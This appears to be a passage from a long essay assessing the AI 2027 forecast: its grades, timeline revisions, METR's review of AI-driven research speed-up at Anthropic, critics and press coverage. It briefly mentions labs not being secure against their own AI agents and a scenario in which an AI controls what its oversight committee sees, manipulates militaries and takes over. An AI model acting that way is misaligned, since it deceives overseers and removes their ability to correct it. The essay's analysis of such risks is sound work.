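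The scenario was also wrong about security. In it, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The group doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic is that secure, because neither is secure against its own AI agents, although their model weights may be better protected.

AI 2027 made its largest error in predicting that the number of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem would grow slowly. The survey it chose had shown no progress by August. The group thinks it may have picked a poor measure, since AI seems to its members to be a much bigger topic than it was a year before. A commenter replied that their impression came from the sort of people they talk to, and that the survey was more trustworthy. One author accepted this as a general rule. The group also wondered whether public concern belongs in the pace score, because AI doesn't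 improve faster when more people worry about it. Removing public concern would have raised the score.

### Other people's scores

The authors chose the predictions, the measures and the averages, so comparing their grading with outside evidence is useful. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an early check written in the autumn of 2025, was more favorable than their own grading. It put the world about one month behind the story and called the predictions for mid-2025 substantially vindicated.

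A better comparison comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so the analysis was not fully independent either. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

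| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
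| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Like AI 2027, these forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. They underestimated revenue far more than AI 2027 did, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure.

Epoch AI also split the respondents by their timelines. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, and the small difference was not statistically significant. This limits what anyone can conclude from AI 2027's grades. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks such scores are weak evidence that AI can replace researchers. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example.

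FutureSearch, which supplied the slowest forecast in the timelines supplement, argued in April 2025 that commercial success might distract companies from the race to AGI. This matters because the scenario requires at least one company to spend most of its resources on AI for its own use. In an October 2025 review, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later*, FutureSearch found that OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its video app Sora, and that xAI's models were probably not speeding up xAI's research at all. Only Anthropic was concentrating heavily on using coding agents to do its own research faster. FutureSearch took this as evidence against a takeoff in 2027. But one such company is enough for the scenario, and a year later the strongest evidence for a speed-up came from Anthropic. Its coding agent was also a commercial success, so in this case there was little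 conflict between selling a product and automating research.

AI 2027 also invites people to bet against its authors. Its website has a page for bets and bounties, and the authors promised thousands of dollars for the best alternative scenarios. A bet would be a stricter test than a self-assessment because both sides have to agree beforehand on what would count as wrong.

### Later, then earlier again

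The authors' published medians are for different milestones, so a later date in one row of the table below does not always mean a slower forecast. The Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is similar to the 2025 superhuman coder milestone but somewhat easier to reach. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

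| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |
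| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 (range for the group) | Same |

All the forecasts are medians except the November 2026 entries. Astral Codex Ten suggested in April 2025 that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", because the other authors' medians fell in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Since August 2026, the forecasts have been explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this point; some forecasters had been assuming it, while others hadn't thought much about it.

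The move to later dates at the end of 2025 came with a new model, the AI Futures Model. It tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed for a given ability therefore counts as much as doubling the number of chips. In the model, AI takes over more of the coding as effective compute grows. Faster coding then improves the software, which raises effective compute further.

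The model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, and the stage ends with the AC. In the second, AI develops research taste until it reaches the SAR level. The third is the intelligence explosion. A single simulation now covers the whole feedback loop, which the old supplements had split between two models.

It still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an AC requires. The group first based this estimate on METR's time horizons, which revived disputes about how long a horizon is enough and whether the trend accelerates.

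Those inputs caused most of the revision in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to a new version of METR's tests and added recent models. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Unlike the first two changes, which rest on measurements, this one rests on his impression of a single product. It saves about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate.

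By August the group had two more ways to set the requirement. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company to a level that would fit full automation of coding. The other, which the group prefers, extends coding uplift, or how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model doubles the part above 1. If the uplift is *u* today, the AC needs *U*, and the excess doubles every *d* months, the wait is

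*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the AC, and a doubling time of five months. At that rate, the AC would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and arrive in May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because its doublings speed up.

The starting value for uplift is hard to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR considered this an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April 2026. With an uplift of 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other numbers, the AC would arrive a year later, in May 2029.

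Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but the same person chose the inputs for each method, and the group admits that the forecasters may have unconsciously leaned towards what they already believed. Lifland put his median well after the model's, as he had in 2025, to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in 2026, had a median of January 2029, between the other two forecasters' medians. The 80% intervals were still very wide, with Lifland's running from June 2027 to October 2070.

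### METR's visit to Anthropic

Less than three months later, the group changed its mind much more sharply, mainly because of one report. METR had sent staff into Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

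METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

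When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, which would make the lower figure misleading. The case for a faster trend is also weaker without Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in the spring and otherwise unchanged progress.

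Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is unfortunate because whether the acceleration can continue matters more to the forecast than its present size. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

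Others at METR considered the results serious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. A few days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, but based this on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed so far.

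### "2027 after all"

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected the SAR to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development, and they urged a pause. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

They first separate AI's contribution to the speedup from other causes. If progress is 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The scenario does not reach that speed until five months later, so on this measure the world was "5 months ahead" of AI 2027.

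The world could be at 75% of the story's pace in August and ahead of it in November because the two figures measure different things. The August score averages many measures of how far AI has come since April 2025, while the November figure concerns how fast one company was moving at a particular moment. AI could therefore still be behind the story in ability while catching up quickly. But in August the group had scored the help that AI gives researchers as one of its slowest measures. A change from far behind to five months ahead in one season suggests that nobody, including the group, had been measuring this help well.

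The result also contradicted the AI Futures Model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the failure but could not settle on one.

They then estimated the date of the SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
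| Extend the trend in which research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these are simple extrapolations, and several are cautious in that they leave out any further speed-up from automation. The earliest date is the least convincing, because filtering the runs treats 1.7 as a known fact and relies on the few runs with inputs extreme enough to produce it. When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR's own range includes much lower values. If Anthropic's true speed-up were 1.3 and AI's share were still 80%, AI would have made progress only 1.24 times as fast. When the group also required the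 runs to match a modest speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's dates moved later.

The group published the post quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, but thought such errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new dates moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also asks why anyone needed METR in order to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress.

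### What else could have sped Anthropic up?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but two weeks later he became the most detailed critic of the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a big cause, but did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments.

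He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If a company doubles its chips for experiments relative to the old trend, software improves about 1.37 (2^0.45) times as fast, with no extra help from AI. In Greenblatt's model, overall progress is then 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly expanded its experiments this way, because researchers who get more done with AI can make good use of more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he calculates that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

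A forecast needs to separate the speedup due to AI's help from the speedup due to extra chips, even if AI also deserves credit for the chips because it made them worth buying. AI's help can grow with every new model, but a company that moves chips from other work into experiments will eventually run out of chips to move. If moving chips explains half of Anthropic's acceleration, extending the trend in a straight line through 2027 overestimates the supply of computing power.

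Tadepalli also doubts the reports of very large productivity gains from AI. By October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model made their work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli and Cotra had both used them to show that AI alone could explain the acceleration. In Tadepalli's first calculation, making labour seven times as fast was enough to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast.

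He now thinks that sevenfold is implausible. If that figure were right, then by Greenblatt's formula a company would be as willing to lose about 91% of its experimental compute as to lose AI, since 7^0.55 × (1 − 0.91)^0.45 ≈ 1. By a similar calculation, it would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up AI. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree with either statement. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers on a similar question, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a labour speed-up of about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12.

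The survey is better designed than the polls because respondents have to name a price. But it comes from a different company, and it compares the newest models with an older one that was already useful, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger than the survey implies.

He takes Google DeepMind's recovery as further evidence. Many observers, including him, had written the company off in 2026 because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would therefore keep pulling ahead. Then DeepMind's new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks, although its own reports on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research had become decisive, DeepMind should have struggled to catch up. It may still lag in its internal models, which outsiders cannot see.

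Tadepalli's other main objection applies even if METR is right about everything. METR's report concerns AI that speeds up AI research, but TED-AI also has to match the best lawyers, managers and scientists. Many people with long timelines accept that AI research may soon be automated but think that progress in other fields will require data from those fields. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more of the same research. METR's evidence doesn't bear on that assumption, so it supports the group's SAR forecast much more than its 35–65% forecast for TED-AI.

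## How did it reach a wide public, and what did readers take from it?

AI 2027 reached its largest audience through other people's retellings. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, but one YouTube video about the story had passed ten million views by March 2026. The retellings tended to include the year and the human extinction but leave out the qualifications. When the authors later revised their dates, several newspapers reported that an expert had pushed back the date of humanity's end.

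### The launch

Kokotajlo and Lifland invited Kevin Roose of The New York Times to their Berkeley office the week before publication, and his column came out on launch day. Vox also covered the forecast and asked in its headline how realistic it was. Alexander announced it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and joined Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

Kokotajlo then talked to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and to Hard Fork, the technology podcast that Roose co-hosts, and he and Lifland talked to Lawfare, which covers law and national security. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, the company Kokotajlo had left a year earlier. Within a few weeks, Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of the Patel interview. Someone put a dancing anime girl in front of the website's dashboard, and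 a San Francisco bar showed the result at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour". Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the attention was perhaps at the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

The website offers the story as text, audio, video and a PDF. In the Lawfare episode *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), the host, Kevin Frazier, praised the graphics but admitted that he had listened to part of the story at 1.25 times normal speed while running. Kokotajlo told him that the website was the best way to read it.

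The group also asked people to bet against it, and had confirmed two bets by its first tally. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. Those odds suit someone with Kokotajlo's dates, but not Lifland, whose median for this milestone was 2030. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. He gets $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, as judged in April 2028, so he has to be about 89% sure to break even. Most of the other offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The group could take that bet only a limited number of times, and asked for bets on what would follow if the explosion did happen.

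Much of the early discussion was about details, as Kokotajlo and colleagues had hoped. On their podcast Risky Business, Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, who both know poker well, discussed whether an AI could manipulate people. Silver argued that good players learn to resist manipulation. Konnikova answered that this is easy in poker, where everyone knows the others are out to beat them, but harder in life, where people also have to stay open to real allies. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that they had tried not to make the story depend on AI's powers of persuasion. The "race" ending still depends on those powers in part, because Agent-5 controls what the oversight committee sees and helps to turn two militaries against each other.

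The AI 2027 team had a better answer to Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View. He calculated that tariffs could make an advanced AI datacentre 15–17% more expensive. The team accepted the figure but pointed out that the computing power used to train the largest AI grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 16% rise in costs would offset about six weeks of growth.

The group most wanted people who disagreed to write rival scenarios. Frazier liked the idea and called it an invitation to write "fanfiction". Some people sent in alternatives, including Yitzi's story of a crash, a war and mass protest, but Lifland told AXRP that they "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". He would have liked more work that built on AI 2027, given how much attention it got.

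### The videos

On 9 July 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI risk, released Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025) on its new YouTube channel, AI in Context. The team had expected its first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. It had 178,000 by the third day, according to a comment in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*. Messinger (2025) reported 8.9 million views by late December in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*. In March 2026, Messinger and Floyd (2026) put the figure above 10 million in *New Video*.

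The video cost about $160,000, including staff time. The producer came from film and the presenter, Aric Floyd, had been an actor, and the result looked more like cinema than a lecture. An email to the 80,000 Hours newsletter's 500,000 subscribers helped at the start. But the team thought the subject itself also attracted viewers, since other people's videos about AI 2027 had been unusually popular too. A story keeps people watching, and viewers shared this video in group chats more than the channel's next one, which was about Grok's MechaHitler episode.

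BBC World Service's *AI2027*, an eight-minute film from 1 August 2025, illustrates the "race" ending with scenes the BBC generated with AI. Most of the film retells the scenario's plot. A critic and one of the scenario's authors then speak for a few sentences each, and the "slowdown" ending appears only in the author's comments.

Kokotajlo later appeared on The Daily Show, an American satirical news programme. *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes him putting the chance of "all humans dead or something similarly bad" at 70%. When the host asked what he meant, he said "extinction". The 70% estimate he had earlier given Roose also covered catastrophic harm short of extinction.

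### What the counts measure

AI 2027 is long, so website visits don't show how many people read it through. The group has not published how many visitors reached either ending. The video figures are more informative because 80,000 Hours also published watch time. Viewers watched for 1.4 million hours in total, which is about nine and a half minutes per view, or 29% of the video. Such an average usually combines some people who watched to the end with many who left early. The video still got a lot of attention for the money, at about 11 cents per hour watched.

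The effect of that attention is unknown. Messinger writes that the team has no good data on who is watching or whether the video changes what they do. She estimates that an hour of watching is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour of reading the 80,000 Hours website. About 97% of the viewers who rated the video liked it, but YouTube mostly shows videos to people it predicts will enjoy them, and only 4% of the traffic came from outside YouTube.

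The nearest thing to an independent check is the Gallup question that AI 2027 used in its own forecast, and the responses had not changed by August 2026. National poll results can therefore stay the same even after videos get ten million views, though this doesn't show that the videos failed.

Counting readers also gives the vice president, who said he had read AI 2027, the same weight as someone who closed the page after ten seconds. The group wanted to change how a few hundred people in Washington and at the AI companies think, so the total number of readers may matter less than who they were.

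Lifland's impression is that many people came to think that powerful AI could arrive quickly, which was what he and his co-authors were trying to tell them. He also thinks that people who took up AI safety because of AI 2027 have a clearer picture of the danger than those who came to it in other ways. Both are guesses, and he would like them to be true. One commenter on the video described a feeling of dread and of having nothing useful to do about it, and worried that this would be common among students graduating after 2027.

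### The year in the title

Kokotajlo and colleagues never said they were confident about 2027. At launch, they explained in the website's first footnote that the story roughly followed their mode, the timeline they thought most likely, and that their median estimates for AGI were somewhat later. Alexander acknowledged in the subtitle of his launch post that it might be 2028.

But far more people saw the title than read the footnotes. The authors weren't always careful either. Kokotajlo told Roose, in the column that The Star reprinted, that AI systems would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", though his own median forecast had moved to 2028 two months earlier.

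The group had picked the title with the help of a survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", to echo his 2021 post, and his second was "Crunchtime 2027". In hindsight, he thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which had no date, would have been better than the title they used. Others involved with the project have defended the name because it is short, sums up the story and probably drew more attention than the alternatives would have. They may well be right, but the title was also the feature that misled people most.

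Some journalists kept the forecast's uncertainty. Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo on his New York Times podcast, Interesting Times, as a "herald of the apocalypse", but told listeners only that a machine god "may be with us" by 2027. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) described a scenario that predicts AI agents will be better than people at virtually every task within two years, and remarked that bold claims are the best way to attract attention in technology. The Week phrased the date as a question in its headline, *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*

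The date of the extinction changed between outlets. In AI 2027, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, and only in one of the two endings. In the BBC's description of its film, AI goes rogue in 2027 and causes humanity's extinction "within a decade". Three days later, Kanchwala (2025), in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, an article about the BBC film for India's Free Press Journal, wrote that the paper predicted the end of humanity by 2037. That date doesn't appear in the plot and seems to come from adding the BBC's decade to 2027. The article also left out the other ending, "slowdown".

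Critics took the year as a deadline too. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic imagines himself gloating at Christmas 2027, so he records his predictions in advance, including that AI will not be meaningfully improving itself. The authors had asked for this kind of public disagreement. But if he turns out to be right, that will count against the title more than the forecast, because the authors' median estimates were later than 2027.

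Lifland told AXRP that the name made people focus on the date more than the group had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn 2027 wasn't the authors' median forecast.

### "Officially postponed"

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on social media that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the story, and that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November, he and his colleagues added the note about modes and medians to the website's introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". The footnote had given the same explanation since April, but more people would see it in the introduction.

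It came too late to prevent much misreading. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus took Kokotajlo's remark as a retraction and wrote that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not come this decade. Marcus's claim went further than Kokotajlo's, since a median of around 2030 means roughly even odds of AGI by then.

The press noticed in January 2026, after the group published its new model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine Inc., went further and opens with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI is only a very good programmer by that month. Superintelligence is eight months away, and people have about three more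 years to live.

The group answered on 27 January. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) sorts the mistakes by outlet:

| Mistake | Where |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of 2027 | The Guardian, Inc., Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with the new model's result for median inputs | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
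| Comparing the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians | The Washington Post |
| Presenting Lifland's forecast as Kokotajlo's | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

Inc. gave Kokotajlo's new forecast for superintelligence as 2034, which suggests a delay of seven years since the previous spring. That comparison makes the revision look bigger than it was, because 2027 was a mode and 2034 is a median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's by about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035. AGI comes before superintelligence, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Inc.'s, but neither shift is close to seven years.

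The group accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A journalist would have had to search for the numbers to compare the same statistic across the two forecasts. Journalists were more clearly at fault for confusing the two forecasters. The new model's website opened with a forecast based on Lifland's inputs and labelled it as his, but Kokotajlo is better known. The group has since made Kokotajlo's forecast the default. A commenter on the correction suggested using a fixed set of words for degrees of probability, as intelligence analysts do.

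The word "delay" also made the forecast sound like a schedule that had slipped. Kokotajlo had revised his median before, mostly toward earlier dates, from around 2050 in early 2020 to 2027 by the end of 2022. He moved it earlier again within three months of the headlines.

The headlines were also more certain about extinction than the authors were. The story can depict only one outcome, and it depicts extinction, which makes a better headline than survival. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thinks an AI that had taken over could keep people alive using few resources, and might do so if it cared about them even slightly.

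### Forecast or planning tool?

AI 2027 was meant as a forecast, and the goal stated on its website is "predictive accuracy." Kokotajlo told Frazier that the story was one of many possible futures, but the one that seemed most likely to the group, and that it would obviously turn out wrong in many ways. Some summaries nevertheless describe it as a hypothetical planning tool and not a literal forecast, and even attribute that view to its authors.

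The other reading is easy to understand. On the same page, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which prepare officers for a war without predicting one. Yoshua Bengio's endorsement on the website recommends the scenario mainly because it helps people notice important questions, and adds that nobody has a crystal ball. Even in January 2026, a science blogger wrote in *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) that the paper "explores (or 'predicts')" an AI explosion, with the second verb in quotation marks.

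The second ending adds to the confusion. Lifland told AXRP that a single ending might have made the authors seem more confident than they were, and that they thought two endings would appeal to more people. Both are good reasons, but they have more to do with communication than accuracy.

In his fullest account of the aim, Lifland says the story should be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the big questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, AI 2027 describes what its authors thought most likely. For the details, they had to pick something. For example, they gave Agent-4 a specific set of goals, to which Lifland recalls assigning only a 10–20% chance. The story presents both kinds of claim with the same confidence, so readers can't tell from the text which is which.

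People also disagreed about what the story was meant to recommend. Its authors say it recommends nothing. The blogger SE Gyges, in a critique reposted on LessWrong as *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, argues that readers take it as a recommendation anyway, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. The critique's main example is an interview with the vice president, and one reader is weak evidence for how most people understood the story. But the American rivalry with China was also among the things YouTube commenters disliked about the 80,000 Hours video. Anyone who remembers only that Chinese spies steal the model in February could easily conclude, as the characters in the "race" ending do, that America should hurry.

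### "A work of fiction"

The charge that AI 2027 is fiction appeared on the first day. Roose called it "rigorously researched science fiction", which he meant partly as praise. He warned that dramatised predictions can turn into apocalyptic fantasy, and that writers who want to hold people's attention may miss boring outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well. He still thought the exercise worth doing. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle, reviewed the report for Roose's column and said the forecast did not seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". Roose's column doesn't include which parts he had in mind.

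A week later, City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, called AI 2027 the AI safety movement's "latest marketing project", written like a doomsday thriller to justify heavy regulation. It compared parts of the story to the products of mental illness. That comparison is abuse, but the article also argues that every field eventually runs out of easy discoveries and that AI was already slowing down. The first point is a serious objection, which the takeoff forecast tries to account for. The second has held up poorly, given what METR found at Anthropic. The group had not yet published a regulatory agenda, though it wrote that spring that it might start on policy recommendations.

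The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), which a blog reproduces, focuses mainly on mood. It presents AI 2027 as the work of "apocalypse-minded researchers" and an example of growing fatalism, but accurately describes the story as a hypothetical scenario.

Marcus makes the most detailed case in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He sympathises with the aim of shaking people out of their passivity, and he had read a little of the story in draft. But he calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and he and the novelist Ewan Morrison describe the techniques that make it convincing. The language starts out neutral and becomes emotional. When the technology gets vague, the scene moves to the White House, where readers learn from a briefing that a new model exists but not how anyone built it. Interactive graphs and footnotes make the story look like research, as in Michael Crichton's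 novels.

Marcus is right that the later models arrive without much explanation. Agent-2, for example, improves by training continuously on AI-generated data. Marcus objects that this works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to generate reliable data about, say, a war between India and Pakistan. He is too quick, though, to mock "iterated distillation and amplification" as Star Trek jargon, since AI safety researchers had been publishing on that idea for years. And no forecaster can describe an algorithm that nobody has invented, but a forecaster can estimate how fast such inventions will come, which is the purpose of the supplements. Marcus calls the supplement on superhuman coding thoughtful, though he thinks it shows only that such a coder could arrive in 2027.

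Marcus also estimates the story's chances. He assumes eight independent steps with a 5% chance each, which gives 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the chance assigned to each step, and at 80% it would be 17%. The steps also aren't independent, because an AI that masters one kind of research makes the next advance more likely. Finally, his figure is for the whole plot of the "race" ending, including the pet-like humans of 2035, and a forecast can get such details wrong and still be right about the danger.

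Marcus's most interesting charge is that AI 2027 helps the companies it criticises. OpenAI and Anthropic want investors to believe that AGI is close, and an independent group was now telling the public the same thing. He adds that the emphasis on China encourages hawks in both countries to fund a faster race. City Journal thought the story was marketing for regulation. It could have both effects, since the same story may make one reader want to ban AI and another want to invest in it. But Marcus names no investor whom AI 2027 persuaded, and the companies were already raising enormous sums before it came out.

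Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of claims about AI, objected to the polish of AI 2027. It called the scenario "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" that passes for science or policy advice, and described the website as a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers. Frazier had used "fanfiction" as a compliment to anyone who might write a rival scenario, and he had admired the same graphics. The authors did want policymakers to read the story, but they openly credited Alexander on the website with making it engaging, so the accusation of disguise is hard to support. The accusation is stronger against the graph that didn't come from the model.

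Kokotajlo answers the charge of fantasy by saying that the ideas came from the AI companies. He told Frazier that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were founded on the idea of building superintelligence, and that their staff had been discussing utopia and extinction for years. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the story seems less wild to people at those companies because many of them expect something like it. He wanted to alert everyone else. This answers critics who think he made the idea up, but not those, such as Marcus, who think the companies are wrong too. Kokotajlo also told Frazier that scenarios complement extrapolating trends and making bets, and that people should keep doing both. *Review: AI 2027*, in Inference Magazine, similarly recommended reading the story both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction from the world of the AI labs.

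## Did it change what US officials thought or did?

Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027 and mentioned it in an interview, and congressional staffers have played the group's tabletop exercise. But there is no good public evidence that the scenario changed a senior official's mind or a government decision. An official can read a forecast without believing it, and can later do what its authors want for some other reason, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

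| Question | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| Did officials read it? | Yes. Vance said in May 2025 that he had. |
| Did they speak of it? | Barely. Vance gave it one sentence and didn't name it. |
| Did it change their views? | No clear case. Vance's statements before and after are much alike. |
| Did they act on it? | No clear case. The White House was still refusing to slow AI down in September 2026. |

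### Vance and "the paper"

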